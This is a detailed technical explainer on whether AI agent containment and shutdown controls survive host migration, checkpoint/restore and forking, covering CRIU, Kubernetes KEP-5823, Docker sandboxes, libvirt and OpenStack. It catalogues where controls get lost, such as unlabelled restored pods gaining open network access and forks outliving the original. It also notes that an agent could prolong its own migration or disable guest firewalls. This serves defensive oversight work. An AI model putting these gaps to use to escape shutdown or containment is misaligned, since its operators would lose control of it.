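# Whether containment and shutdown controls survive AI agents moving between hosts

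## How a running agent is moved and where its controls sit

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model picks actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary programs carry them out. Operators usually run those programs inside a container or a virtual machine to protect the rest of the computer from bad commands. An operator can also pause a container or virtual machine, copy it and start it again on another physical machine, and the programs inside mostly carry on as before. Data centres have done this with virtual machines since the mid-2000s.

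An agent's controls do not always move with it. The rule that blocks a website, the means of stopping the agent and the record of what it did often sit on the machine where the agent started. After a move, the rule may apply to a machine the agent has left, and the stop command may go to a process that no longer exists.

Here, the *host* is the physical machine with its operating system or hypervisor. The *workload* is the container or virtual machine that holds the agent's running programs and files. A move takes the workload from a source host to a destination host. A *kill switch* is any means an operator has to stop an agent or cut off what it needs to act.

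### Containers, virtual machines and orchestrators

A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, isolates from everything else on the machine. All containers on a host share that kernel. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes, uses the usual isolation mechanisms: namespaces, which limit what a process can see; cgroups, which limit how much memory and processor time it can use; and filters on system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel.

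A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program on the host, the hypervisor, creates it and gives it a share of the real processor and memory. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a process inside the virtual machine cannot reach the host's processes or files beyond the boundaries that the operator set. Agents write and run code that nobody has reviewed, so a container's shared kernel looks risky. "If it's shared, it's vulnerable," said Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA on a panel that the OpenInfra community's publication Superuser covered in April 2026. Many agent platforms therefore use microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) lists E2B and Amazon's AgentCore among the platforms that give each agent its own microVM.

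An orchestrator assigns each workload to a host and determines its settings. In Kubernetes, the best-known orchestrator, an operator specifies what should run, and the software selects a host and starts the containers there in a unit called a pod.

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine or workload started with. A remote party can check the signature before sending the machine a key or private data. Attestation matters most for confidential VMs, whose memory the processor protects even from the host that runs them. On the same panel, Kaiser argued that logs, workload and hardware all need such evidence, and that one component without it breaks the whole chain. The evidence describes a start on particular hardware, so it is unclear what it still proves if the hardware later changes.

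### The parts of an agent

When an agent moves, the model usually stays where it is, because it runs as a separate service that the agent reaches over the network. The *harness* is the program that calls the model, runs the tool calls the model requests and feeds back the results. Commands run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment with files, a shell and limited outside access.

Where the harness runs greatly affects what moves with the agent. On the hosted platforms that Wu and colleagues describe, the microVM contains the harness, the workspace and the tool processes, and only the model is outside. Moving that microVM also moves the harness and every approval rule written into it.

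OpenAI's developer guide, *Sandbox Agents*, recommends running the harness in infrastructure that the operator trusts and using the sandbox to run commands and change files. The harness handles model calls, human approvals, tracing and recovery. The guide says that running the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for prototypes. A worked example, *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents*, applies the split to rewriting code (the title refers to migrating code, not to moving between machines). A trusted process on the operator's side holds the credentials, the policy and the audit log, and the sandbox receives the files for one task. When the task ends, that process writes the log and deletes the sandbox. The split is meant for security. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advises builders to assume that someone will try to hijack the agent with planted text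 and steal data, and so to keep credentials away from the place where model-written code runs.

If a sandbox is lost under this layout, the harness can restore the agent's state in a fresh container and continue from the last checkpoint. Approvals survive because the harness stores them on its own side. A manifest lists the files, environment variables and user accounts that a sandbox starts with, but OpenAI notes that it applies only when the harness creates a new one. A run that resumes an existing session keeps the old settings, so if an operator tightens the user accounts in the manifest during the pause, the change does not affect that agent.

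Docker's product for coding agents on a developer's own computer runs the agent inside a microVM, where it has full administrator rights. The controls sit in a proxy, a relay program on the host that all outbound TCP traffic must pass through. Docker's *Architecture* traces one request. The agent prepares a call to an outside service with a dummy value in place of the API key (the secret that identifies the customer). If the network policy permits the destination, the proxy replaces the dummy value with the real key and sends the request on. The reply returns by the same path, and the real key never enters the microVM.

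Keeping the proxy outside the virtual machine is a sensible defence against the agent. The agent has administrator rights and can rewrite almost anything inside the machine, so a rule kept there would restrain only an agent that chose to respect it. But when somebody copies the workload, the copied microVM contains the dummy key and not the proxy. On a host without an equivalent proxy, the agent might fail to log in anywhere, or it might reach the open network with whatever credentials it had saved to its files.

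### Four kinds of movement

Operators move agents in four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the running state goes along.

In a *live migration*, the hypervisor copies a running virtual machine's memory to the destination host while the machine keeps working, then pauses the machine briefly and resumes it there. The pause, during which the machine runs on neither host, is called the *blackout*. Cloud companies use live migration to repair or update hardware without stopping their customers' programs. According to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*, the virtual machine keeps its IP addresses, metadata, stored data, application state and network settings. The cloud provider starts the move, and the customer whose agent is running inside the machine has no part in carrying it out.

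*Checkpoint and restore* saves a workload's running state to files and later recreates it from them, on the same host or another. The usual tool for Linux containers is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). Kubernetes' *Announcing the Checkpoint/Restore Working Group* (2026) lists many uses, including better use of the capacity that AI chatbots and other interactive programs occupy, recovery of long jobs after a failure, and moves between hosts for maintenance or load balancing. Agents are good candidates for the first use, better use of capacity, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an agent's virtual machine is nearly idle while the harness waits for the model, yet occupies physical memory for the whole task.

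*KEP-5823* (2026), Kubernetes' design proposal for saving and restoring whole pods, limits its initial version to restoring a pod on the same host and leaves restoring on another host and live migration to later proposals. According to the proposal, operators doing maintenance now typically evict the pod and let a new one start elsewhere, which loses whatever was in memory.

A *fork* starts a second copy from a saved state, often while the first copy continues. Much of the demand comes from training and search. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), on training agents to operate graphical interfaces, restores one saved container into several independent branches, so that each can try a different continuation without repeating the earlier steps. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that E2B, an existing product, took 1,072 milliseconds to save a sandbox and 425 to restore it, while a baseline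 that copied the files and replayed the agent's past actions took 14.2 seconds to restore one. At about a second per copy, forking can be a routine step in an agent's work.

A fork can also cross from one company's machines to another's. Temporal, which sells software for long-running workflows, describes on its blog how a developer can pause an agent in a local Docker sandbox, save its files and start a copy with the same conversation history at the hosted provider Daytona. The copy has an independent lifecycle, and the sample code sets it to keep running when the workflow that started it closes, so stopping the original does not stop the copy.

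*Rebuilding* an agent elsewhere requires its files, notes and conversation history, but not its running processes. Operators do it to recover from a failure or to change providers. OpenAI's harness can load a saved workspace into a new sandbox, including memory files in which the agent recorded lessons from earlier runs. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a fuller protocol that lets the operator replace the host, the harness or even the model while preserving the agent's identity and memory. The protocol checks the saved state before changing anything at the destination, opens new harness sessions there, and can pass along a reference to a secret instead of the secret itself. If the conversion fails, the software must restore the destination's files or leave the new agent inactive.

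In all four cases, an operator orders the move, or software starts it according to the operator's settings. An agent that copies itself to another machine without permission is getting around its controls, which is a separate problem that researchers test for separately. In an ordinary migration, a control can be lost even if the agent does nothing unusual, because nobody set up the control on the new host.

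### Where the controls sit

A *host-bound* control is one whose rules, state or enforcing program belong to one host. A *workload-bound* control is tied to the workload's identity, so it applies on whichever host runs the workload. Most agents are subject to both.

| Where the control sits | Examples | What a move does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the workload | Approval rules in a harness that shares the sandbox; file permissions; a log file in the workspace | It travels with the memory or files that the operator copies, but the agent may be able to alter it |
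| Host kernel | Namespaces, memory and processor limits, and system-call filters on a container | The destination's kernel has to apply the limits afresh |
| Host process | Docker's proxy, with its network policy and keys; a supervisor that can kill the agent; a log collector | It stays behind unless someone runs the same program with the same rules at the destination |
| Network | Firewall rules; lists of permitted addresses | The result depends on whether the rule names the workload, or an address or port that belongs to the source host |
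| Orchestrator | Rules about which hosts may run the workload; resource limits; the command that deletes a pod | It does not depend on the source host, but works only if the orchestrator knows about the new copy |
| Model or credential provider | Revoking an API key; limits on use; the provider's own record of requests | It applies wherever the workload runs, so long as the workload still uses that provider and that key |

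The same control can belong in a different row depending on the technology. A system-call filter on a container belongs to the host's kernel. If the same process runs inside a virtual machine, the kernel that applies the filter is part of the workload, so a live migration moves the kernel and the filter along with the process.

The control in the last row of the table holds up best when an agent moves, but it is rather blunt. An operator who revokes the model key stops the agent, and any forks that share the key, from making new decisions on any host. A script that the agent has already started will keep running. Janet Kuo of Google told the panel in Superuser that the logging system should sit entirely outside the sandbox, because the agent's output is untrusted. This is good advice for keeping the log trustworthy, but it makes the log one more thing that a copy of the workload does not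 contain.

### Carried along, rebuilt or lost

A move has three possible outcomes for each control. The control is *carried along* if it is part of what the operator copied. It is *rebuilt at the destination* if software there sets it up again from a saved description or a central store. Otherwise it is *lost*, and the destination's defaults apply instead.

Docker's command for moving a sandbox from a developer's computer to Docker's cloud produces all three outcomes at once. It is a case of rebuilding, because the command copies the file system and creates a new sandbox from it, with a new identifier and no running processes. Docker's *Move a sandbox* lists the effects. The files transfer, including any credentials that the agent wrote into them when it signed in to a service. The cloud recreates the network rules from the agent's standard package, along with the processor and memory limits,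 which it rounds up to the nearest size on offer. Network rules that the developer added locally do not transfer, and keys in the local secret store stay on the developer's computer.

Restrictions on particular web methods and paths, which might let an agent read from a service but not write to it, have no equivalent in the cloud. The command warns about this and asks the user to confirm, though an option skips that step. An employer's central rules also stay on the host, according to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*. These claims come from the vendor's own documentation, but a vendor has little reason to invent a gap like this in its product.

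Losing a rule does not always give the agent more freedom, because the cloud account may either allow or deny every connection by default. The operator has to check at the destination to find out which. The cloud copy also gains an expiry time, typically one hour unless the operator sets another. When an agent moves from the cloud to a local machine, Docker's command creates the local copy and then tries to stop the cloud sandbox, but does not guarantee that it stops. A cloud sandbox keeps running even with no agent in it, so until the operator checks, two sandboxes may be running, each under its own rules.

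## Containers: what the documentation and code say is restored

Docker's command for moving a sandbox copies the agent's files but not its running processes. CRIU, the usual checkpoint tool for Linux containers, saves the processes too, so a command that was half finished when the operator saved the container can continue from the same point. CRIU must then restore the kernel's restrictions on those processes. It can restore some of these by itself but needs the destination host's help with others. It is unclear whether CRIU can restore two restrictions that agent sandboxes have started to use.

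### How CRIU saves and rebuilds a container

Operators rarely run CRIU directly. To save a container, Podman, a program for running containers, calls runc, a lower-level program that creates and starts them, and runc starts CRIU. In Kubernetes, the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each host, calls the host's container software to save the pod. That software then calls runc or a similar program, which starts CRIU.

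CRIU first freezes the container's processes so that their memory does not change during the copy. Some of the information it needs is available only from inside a process, so CRIU injects a small piece of code, which its developers call the parasite. The parasite connects to the main CRIU program through a local socket and carries out its commands. CRIU then saves the process tree, open files, user and group IDs, pipes, sockets, mount points and memory to a set of image files, according to Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems*. For some of the data, CRIU runs ordinary Linux tools such as `ip`, `iptables` and `tar` and stores their output.

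Freezing a container with a lot of memory can take a while, so for a migration CRIU can copy the memory in rounds while the container keeps running. Each round after the first copies only the pages that changed since the previous one, and CRIU freezes the container for the last round.

To restore the container, CRIU starts on the destination and creates child processes to match the saved process tree. Each child becomes one of the saved processes by reopening its files, loading its memory at the same addresses and continuing from where the original stopped. A restored process therefore begins as a copy of CRIU, with CRIU's permissions, which are usually much wider than the container's, so CRIU has to apply the container's restrictions before the agent's code runs again.

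### Which restrictions come back

| Control | Where the restored setting comes from | What the destination host has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | The saved image and the container's configuration | The shared namespaces, if the container joins an existing pod |
| Memory and processor limits | The configuration | A new cgroup with those limits |
| Seccomp filter (limits on system calls) | The saved image | A kernel that supports the filter |
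| SELinux or AppArmor label | The saved image | A policy that defines the label and lets CRIU switch a process to it |
| Seccomp listener held by an outside supervisor | Unclear | A new supervisor, at least |
| Landlock file rules | Unclear | Probably a fresh start of the sandbox |

Handling namespaces is straightforward for a container that runs alone, but containers in a Kubernetes pod share some of their namespaces. According to Red Hat (2021), developers had to change CRIU and the software above it so that a container could be taken out of one pod and attached to the namespaces of another. The restored container uses the second pod's network, so the agent is now subject to whatever network restrictions apply to that pod.

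Memory and processor limits come from the configuration, and the kubelet gives the restored pod a new place in the host's cgroup tree. In KEP-5823, the Kubernetes proposal for saving whole pods, however, the saved record contains the limits in force at the checkpoint, which may differ from those the operator had asked for. If an operator lowers an agent's memory limit and the checkpoint happens before the kubelet applies the change, the restored pod gets the old limit, and the operator has to lower it again. The proposal leaves open whether a later version should save the pending change.

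CRIU saves a process's seccomp filter along with the process and reinstalls it on restore. A restored agent therefore has the filter from when the operator saved the agent, which does not include any system call bans the operator has added since.

SELinux and AppArmor are harder to restore because the saved image contains only part of the control. SELinux gives every process and file a label, and a policy on the host lists what each label permits. A typical container process has the type `container_t` and a unique pair of category numbers. Under the usual policy, it can read, write and run only files labelled `container_file_t`. AppArmor similarly attaches a named profile to a process.

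CRIU saves a process's SELinux label, but the rules for what that label allows stay in the host's policy. The destination's policy also has to let CRIU switch the restored process to that label. CRIU's *Security Enhanced Linux* explains that a standard package, container-selinux, grants this permission for containers. Restoring a process that runs as a system service will probably fail without extra policy. An operator will notice a failed restore, but if the destination has a different version of the policy, the restore can succeed and the same label can give the process different permissions. This mismatch is unlikely among one company's identical machines and more plausible between two cloud providers.

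Forks raise a smaller problem. If an operator restores one saved container twice on the same host, and CRIU gives both copies the original label, they have the same category numbers, so SELinux can't keep one copy out of the other's files.

### The wrong label in Podman

In 2018, a Red Hat engineer added checkpointing to Podman, which allowed it to save a running container and restore it later. He says he never looked at the SELinux labels of the restored processes. When he submitted code for moving containers between hosts at the end of January 2019, Podman's automatic tests began to fail because SELinux had blocked a process in a test container from connecting to a socket outside it. The connection came from CRIU's parasite code, which was trying to reach the main CRIU program, but SELinux could not distinguish this from a container trying to break out.

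He fixed that by having CRIU label the socket to match the container. While doing so, he found a worse problem. The Linux distribution Fedora shipped CRIU without SELinux support, and a process restored by that build kept CRIU's own label. A container that had run as `container_t` came back as `container_runtime_t`, the label of the software that manages containers on the host, so SELinux applied that software's rules to the container. The restored container worked normally, so a test of whether it worked would not have revealed the fault. The container's other protections may well have held, and there is no sign that anyone exploited the fault.

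CRIU now restores the SELinux label just before it creates a process's threads, because SELinux generally refuses to change the label of a process that already has several. CRIU then runs under the container's restrictions while it still has to choose the threads' ID numbers. To allow this, the engineer slightly widened what containers could do by adding a rule to his own machine's policy that let them write to the relevant kernel setting.

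Red Hat lists support for SELinux, AppArmor and seccomp among the things Podman needed before it could move a container without losing state. An operator can check whether Podman restored the security labels correctly by running `ps -Z`, which prints each process's label, before the checkpoint and after the restore.

### Rules that depend on a supervisor

Some newer agent sandboxes rely on a supervisor, a program that monitors the sandboxed process from outside. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one such sandbox for commands and scripts that an agent runs on a developer's computer. It enforces rules that the operator can set in advance with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files and TCP ports a process can use. For decisions that depend on what the agent does, such as which address it connects to, Sandlock installs a seccomp filter that pauses the system call and notifies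 the supervisor, which then refuses the call or allows it. The supervisor receives these notifications through an open file called a listener.

It is unclear whether CRIU can restore Landlock rules or seccomp listeners, and there are reasons to doubt both. The Kubernetes proposal mentions neither. The supervisor that uses a seccomp listener runs outside the container, so a checkpoint of the container leaves it out, and somebody has to start another one and connect it to processes that are already running. The kernel keeps Landlock rules in its own record of a process, so CRIU would need a way to read them out and install them again. Until someone publishes a test, operators should assume that a restore loses both.

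Starting a new supervisor may not be enough, because the old one may have changed the rules during the run. With Sandlock, the application that launched the agent can withdraw network access once the agent has finished installing packages and begins to run untrusted code. If that change is recorded only in the old supervisor, a new one that starts from the original policy will restore the agent's network access. The old supervisor also keeps the process count, the running total of memory use and the addresses it looked up for each permitted website when the sandbox started.

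A restore would also skip Sandlock's startup checks. Sandlock holds a program back until the supervisor is ready, so that no untrusted code runs unsupervised, but a restored program is already past that point. Sandlock also will not start if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old (it needs Linux 6.12 or later). Starting a fresh sandbox at the destination under the current rules and giving it the agent's files is more cautious. The operator then loses the running processes, though that may not matter much for short commands.

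### Kubernetes in 2026

Kubernetes had been able to save a single container for some years before 2026. *KEP-2008* introduced this for forensic work, so that an investigator could copy a suspicious container without stopping it or letting it detect the copy. According to CRIU, the feature appeared in early form in version 1.25 and reached beta in version 1.30. It saved containers but left restoring them to the underlying container software.

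KEP-5823 adds both saving and restoring for whole pods. It came out of the Checkpoint/Restore Working Group, which Kubernetes announced in January 2026. Kubernetes (2026) released it on 26 August in version 1.37 as an alpha (early) feature that is off by default. The host's container software also has to support the new save and restore calls. Linuxiac's preview of the next version, due in December, *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026), does not cover checkpoints.

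The first version, which restores only on the same host, does not guarantee that a pod keeps its IP address. It is still worth following in detail, because the developers intend to build live migration on top of it. A restore goes like this:

1. A user creates an ordinary pod with one extra field, `restoreFrom`, which names the checkpoint.
2. The Kubernetes API server, which receives all such requests, checks that the user has permission to restore from that checkpoint. It also compares the new pod's specification with the saved one and rejects any difference, apart from fields such as the choice of host.
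3. The scheduler places the pod on the host that has the saved files.
4. The host sets up storage and networking as it would for a new pod.
5. The kubelet repeats the comparison and asks the container software to restore the processes. The pod gets a new unique ID.

The comparison in the second step stops a user from restoring an agent into a pod with weaker security settings, but it also stops the operator from strengthening them. If an operator saves an agent, finds that its pod has too many privileges and tries to restore it with fewer, Kubernetes refuses because the specification no longer matches. The operator can change memory and processor limits after the restore, but most security settings have to stay as they were. The new pod still goes through the usual admission checks, so a cluster-wide rule that the operator has added since the checkpoint can reject it.

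Some operators run a filtering proxy beside the agent, in a second container in the same pod (a sidecar). A checkpoint of the agent's container alone would omit the proxy. KEP-5823 checkpoints the whole pod, including running sidecars, and restores them in a running state, so the proxy is restored along with the agent.

The effect on stopping an agent is less welcome. In the first version the original pod always keeps running after a checkpoint, because the developers have postponed the option to stop it until they work on migration. Restoring while the original still runs therefore creates a fork, and the operator has to delete both pods. Even that may not be final, since a checkpoint can outlive the pod it came from, and anyone with permission to restore it can start the agent again with its memory intact. Kubernetes does not give the controllers that automatically replace pods this permission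 by default, which makes an accidental revival less likely. An operator who wants an agent to stay stopped should delete its checkpoints as well. (What Kubernetes does when it loses contact with a host is a separate problem, which belongs with the distributed-systems argument.)

The proposal's security section is frank about the main risk. With the older feature, saving a container required administrator access to the host. KEP-5823 lets ordinary users save a pod if they have permission in its namespace, which in Kubernetes means a section of the cluster that one team might use (a different thing from a Linux namespace). The saved files contain everything in the pod's memory, including passwords and keys. The developers limit the danger in several ways:

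- A checkpoint and the pod restored from it must be in the same Kubernetes namespace.
- Creating a checkpoint, reading its description and restoring from it need separate permissions.
- Users cannot edit the saved specification that Kubernetes uses for the comparison.
- The kubelet rejects any file path that leads outside its checkpoint directory.

These measures control who can use the Kubernetes interface. They do little against someone who already has administrator access to the host, where the files are stored.

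Several issues must be resolved before the feature can move to beta. A restored pod may hold an expired version of the token it uses to identify itself to Kubernetes. For now, the developers advise turning off the automatic supply of these tokens and having the application fetch a new one after a restore. They also warn that passwords, environment variables and host names in memory are restored unchanged, and that Kubernetes cannot identify and remove them. If an agent's harness read its permissions into memory at startup, the restored agent would have the old permissions unless the harness rechecks them.

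### Network policies after a restore

A Kubernetes network policy selects pods by label, such as `app: myapp`, and lists the connections they may make. These labels are tags that users attach to pods, not SELinux labels. Kubernetes stores the policy centrally, but a network plugin on each host has to turn it into filtering rules. The policy therefore survives the loss of a host, but the plugin has to recreate the rules on whichever host the pod starts.

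If somebody creates a policy and a pod at about the same time, the pod may run unprotected until the plugin has processed the policy. After that, the plugin should isolate each new pod before any of its containers start. The same gap should apply to a restored pod, since KEP-5823 sets up its network as it would a new pod's. The gap may matter more for a restored agent, because it may resume in the middle of a task and try to connect at once, whereas a new container usually spends some time starting up. An operator can avoid the gap by creating the policy well before the restore.

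A less obvious weakness is that, under the Kubernetes proposal, a user could restore an agent without the label that its network policy depends on. The comparison that Kubernetes makes before a restore covers the pod's specification but not its labels, which are in the pod's metadata. In the proposal's worked example, the saved pod has the label `app: myapp` and the pod that restores it has no labels, though the example may be abbreviated. If a cluster blocks only pods with a particular label, an agent restored without that label would have open network access. A policy that covers every pod in the namespace does not have this weakness.

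Existing connections are less of a concern because the first version closes all established TCP connections at the checkpoint. The restored agent must reconnect, and the destination's rules apply to each new connection. Future live migration is meant to keep connections open, so its developers will have to decide what happens to any that the destination's policy forbids.

### Secrets in checkpoint files

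A checkpoint contains a copy of the container's memory, which for an agent often includes API keys, access tokens and passwords. Stopping the container does not revoke these credentials, so anyone who later obtains the checkpoint files can extract the credentials and use any that still work, without restoring the agent. The files also tend to accumulate. In the first version of KEP-5823, the kubelet removes the remains of failed checkpoints but leaves completed ones for the operator or a separate tool to delete.

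Stoyanov and colleagues point out that Docker, Podman and Kubernetes did not encrypt checkpoints by default, so administrators had to add their own protection. They usually let CRIU write the files and then encrypted them, which left readable secrets on the disk for a time. Encrypting the data as it streams to another machine avoids this, but each operator has to build the connection, and an attacker with access to the file system could replace the socket and intercept the data.

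CRIUsec builds encryption into CRIU. At each checkpoint, it generates a random key, uses it to encrypt the data before writing anything to disk, and then encrypts that key with the public key from a certificate. Only the holder of the matching private key can restore the container. CRIUsec encrypts each memory page separately without changing its size, so CRIU can still save only the changed pages and remove duplicates.

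CRIUsec also detects tampering. For each memory page it computes an HMAC, a checksum that requires a secret key, from the page's address, the process ID and the encrypted contents. It then combines all the checksums with XOR, an operation whose result does not depend on the order, because CRIU reads pages back in a different order from the one in which it wrote them:

$$D = \bigoplus_i \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{address}_i, \text{process ID}_i, \text{ciphertext}_i)$$

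If $D$ at restore differs from the stored value, the restore fails. This matters for agents because an attacker who could edit a checkpoint might change only the approval rules in the harness's memory.

In the developers' tests, CRIUsec was on average 1.57 times as fast as existing encryption tools for programs that use a lot of memory. For programs with many processes, it was up to 100 times as fast, probably because these programs produce many small files, which the other tools had to handle separately. The developers call the evaluation preliminary. They assume that the container software is trustworthy and that the keys are in secure storage, so the design would not protect against an attacker who controls the host's container software.

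CRIUsec could also help stop agents, although its developers do not present it that way. An operator who keeps the private key off the hosts can withhold it to prevent anyone from restoring the agent from an encrypted checkpoint. Kubernetes has not adopted anything like this. Two years after CRIUsec, KEP-5823 treats encryption of stored checkpoints as out of scope and a job for CRIU, and tells operators to guard the files like any other secret.

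Keeping the real keys out of the container is a simpler defence. With Docker's proxy, for example, a checkpoint of the agent would contain only the dummy key. If an agent does hold real keys, its operator should revoke them when stopping the agent, because deleting the checkpoints doesn't remove copies that someone has already made.

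## Virtual machines: what is copied and what stays on the old host

CRIU has to reapply a container's restrictions because it copies the processes without the kernel that was restricting them. Live migration copies a virtual machine's own kernel, the guest kernel, so the restrictions that kernel enforces keep working after the move. It does not copy firewalls, proxies or monitors outside the machine, so other software has to set them up at the destination, preferably before the agent resumes there.

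### Copying memory while the machine runs

Most live migrations use pre-copy, in which the hypervisor copies all of the machine's memory and then recopies the changed pages in rounds, much as CRIU can for a container. When few pages are left, it pauses the machine, sends those pages and the processor's state, and resumes the machine on the destination host.

*Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) described the version of live migration that most later systems build on. Svärd, Walsh and colleagues credit it with the first demonstration, but the paper names an earlier pre-copy system, NomadBIOS, and a VMware product that probably worked in a similar way.

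The length of each round depends on the machine's memory $M$, the network bandwidth $B$ and the rate $D$ at which the machine changes its memory. Copying everything once takes $M/B$ seconds. During that time the machine changes $D \times M/B$ of its memory, and copying those changes takes $D/B$ times as long as the round before. If $D$ stays constant, round $i$, counting from zero, lasts

$$t_i = \frac{M}{B}\left(\frac{D}{B}\right)^i$$

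Take a machine with 16 GB of memory that changes 0.25 GB per second, and a network that carries 1.25 GB per second. Each round is a fifth as long as the last:

| Round | Data to copy | Time | Is the agent running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 GB | 12.8 s | Yes |
| 1 | 3.2 GB | 2.56 s | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 GB | 0.51 s | Yes |
| 3 | 0.13 GB | 0.10 s | Yes |
| Final copy | 0.026 GB | 0.02 s | No |

The agent keeps working on the source host during about 16 seconds of copying, then stops for about 0.02 seconds. If it starts a large compilation and changes 1 GB per second instead, the pause after the same four rounds is about 5 seconds.

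Real machines change their memory at varying rates. In one test, Clark and colleagues moved a busy web server with 800 MB of memory. The first three rounds sent 677, 127 and 39 MB, so the amount fell by a factor of about five and then only three. Every machine has some pages that it changes almost constantly, and these have to be copied during the pause. The web server was down for 210 milliseconds, 201 to copy the last 18 MB and 9 to resume. A multiplayer game server with 64 MB was down for 60 milliseconds, and the players did not notice.

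If a machine changes its memory faster than the network can copy it, the rounds never get shorter. Clark and colleagues wrote a small program that changed memory at 320 gigabits per second, far faster than their network could carry. An agent could do the same, by accident or on purpose, and prolong its own migration. It could not prevent the move, because the hypervisor can stop copying in rounds and pause the machine, though this makes the blackout longer. The researchers also tried having the guest kernel suspend any process that changed too many pages. This is a poor defence against an agent with administrator rights, which could alter the guest kernel.

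### Switching first and copying afterwards

Unlike pre-copy migration, post-copy migration resumes the machine on the destination before copying most of its memory. The hypervisor pauses the machine, sends only the minimal state it needs to run, and copies the rest in the background after the machine resumes. If the machine needs a page that has not arrived, it waits while the hypervisor fetches that page from the source. Binghamton University's lecture slides *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2020) cite Hines, Deshpande and Gopalan (2009) for the method.

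Post-copy moves each memory page only once, so it finishes even if the machine is changing its memory quickly. But for a while neither host has a complete copy. *A Taxonomy of Live Migration Management in Cloud Computing* (He and Buyya, 2021) reports that operators have not widely adopted post-copy, partly because a crash during the copy loses the machine.

The order also affects what an operator can do about a missing control. Until a pre-copy migration switches hosts, the operator can cancel it, and the agent carries on under the source host's rules. With post-copy, the agent is already running on the destination when the bulk of the copying begins, and its newest memory exists only there. The destination's controls therefore have to be ready at the very start. (A stop order that arrives during either kind of copy raises harder questions, which belong to distributed systems.)

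Google was carrying out at least a million live migrations a month, with an average downtime of 50 milliseconds, according to He and Buyya. At that volume, nobody can check each machine's controls by hand, and even a rare failure to rebuild a control would happen regularly.

### Why controls inside the machine survive

The hypervisor copies the machine's memory, processor registers and virtual device state without having to interpret what the memory contains. The kernel's record of each open network connection is copied too, so a game server's players do not have to reconnect. Clark and colleagues saw this as a main advantage over moving individual processes.

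Live migration also preserves a sandbox inside the virtual machine. It is unclear whether CRIU can restore Landlock rules or a seccomp listener, but live migration does not use CRIU. If Sandlock and its supervisor both run inside the virtual machine, the hypervisor copies the kernel's rules, the supervisor's memory and the connection between them. A network permission that the supervisor withdrew before the move stays withdrawn. A firewall in the guest kernel also keeps its rules and its list of open connections.

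The same copying preserves any damage the agent has done. If the agent has used administrator rights to switch off the guest's firewall, the firewall will still be off at the destination.

Clark and colleagues deliberately designed their system so that the machine would need nothing from its old host, because the usual reason for moving it is to switch that host off. They assumed that its disk was on network storage that both hosts could reach. A control on the old host is exactly the kind of dependency that they wanted to eliminate, and several common controls are of this kind:

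- firewall rules that the host applies to the machine's traffic;
- connection tables, in which the host records the connections it has allowed or whose addresses it has rewritten;
- settings of the virtual switch, the program that connects the host's virtual machines to the network;
- proxies, such as the one that Docker uses to supply API keys;
- monitors that inspect the machine from the hypervisor's side.

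The hypervisor process is also new at the destination, so the destination's configuration has to reapply any limits that the source host placed on the old process, such as a security label or a memory cap.

### Rules by name and connections by memory

libvirt, a common toolkit for managing virtual machines on Linux, stores firewall rules separately from the machine's definition. In the example in libvirt's *Network Filters*, the definition refers to a filter called `clean-traffic`. That filter contains no rules of its own and refers to further filters, which do things like stop the machine from using another machine's address. Migration passes on the name, and the destination has to supply the rules.

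According to Red Hat's *18.12.12. Limitations*, a page from an older administration guide, libvirt supports migration only if the destination has every filter the machine references, directly or through other filters. Red Hat's *18.12.8. References to Other Filters* adds that all of them must be available when a machine starts. A missing filter should therefore make the migration fail, which the operator will notice. A filter with the right name but looser rules would probably cause no error, much like a mismatched SELinux policy. Operators can guard against this by distributing filters to all hosts from one place and comparing them before a move.

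Connection tables are harder to reproduce because they record what has happened on one host. In Red Hat's bug report *During live migration kubevirt VMs using primary UDN l2 topology breaks egress*, virtual machines' outgoing connections broke when the machines moved. The source host had been replacing each machine's address with its own on outgoing traffic. After the move, the guest kernel still had its half of the connection, but the outside service had been connected to the old host's address. Red Hat closed the report as "Not a Bug".

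Losing the connection table can improve security. An old report on Launchpad, a public bug tracker, describes a host that allowed two machines to exchange test messages. After the operator deleted the rule that permitted this, the messages kept flowing because the host still had the connection in its table. If an operator copied such a table to the destination, the agent would keep a connection that the current rules forbid. Starting with an empty table makes the destination apply its current rules to the traffic, but it breaks some connections. For most agents the security benefit outweighs this disruption, since a harness can usually repeat a failed request.

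### How OpenStack rebuilds a port's rules

OpenStack is open-source software for running clouds. Its Nova component manages virtual machines, and its Neutron component manages their networks. Neutron can use OVN, a system that stores a central description of the network and turns it into rules for Open vSwitch, the virtual switch on each host. Each virtual machine connects to the switch through a port, and the firewall rules belong to that port.

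OpenStack's *Live Migration with ML2/OVN* gives the order of events under a setting that has been the default since release 2026.2:

1. Nova chooses a destination, and Neutron records an inactive link between the machine's port and that host.
2. The destination creates the machine's network interface and attaches it to the virtual switch.
3. OVN's program on the destination detects the interface and writes the port's rules into the switch.
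4. Neutron confirms that the rules are in place and tells Nova that the port is ready.
5. The hypervisor copies the memory, pauses the machine on the source and resumes it on the destination.
6. The hypervisor sends a short announcement through the new port, and OVN opens the port to traffic.
7. Nova makes the link to the destination active and the link to the source inactive, then removes the old interface.

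The rules are therefore in place before the agent arrives. The only suitable signal for the confirmation in the fourth step is a counter that tracks the destination's progress through all its network changes, not just this machine's. The counter could pass the expected number before the new interface exists, so a simpler check could report that the host was up to date while the agent's port had no rules. To prevent this, Neutron waits until OVN has detected the interface, then raises the target number and waits for the destination to reach it.

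The sixth step adds a second safeguard, which Hrachyshka (2022) introduced in a patch to OVN. The destination host blocks all traffic to and from the port until it detects the announcement. The patch was meant to prevent duplicate packets while both hosts had a port for the same machine, but it also keeps the destination port closed by default. If operators turn the blocking off, the port opens at once but keeps its firewall rules.

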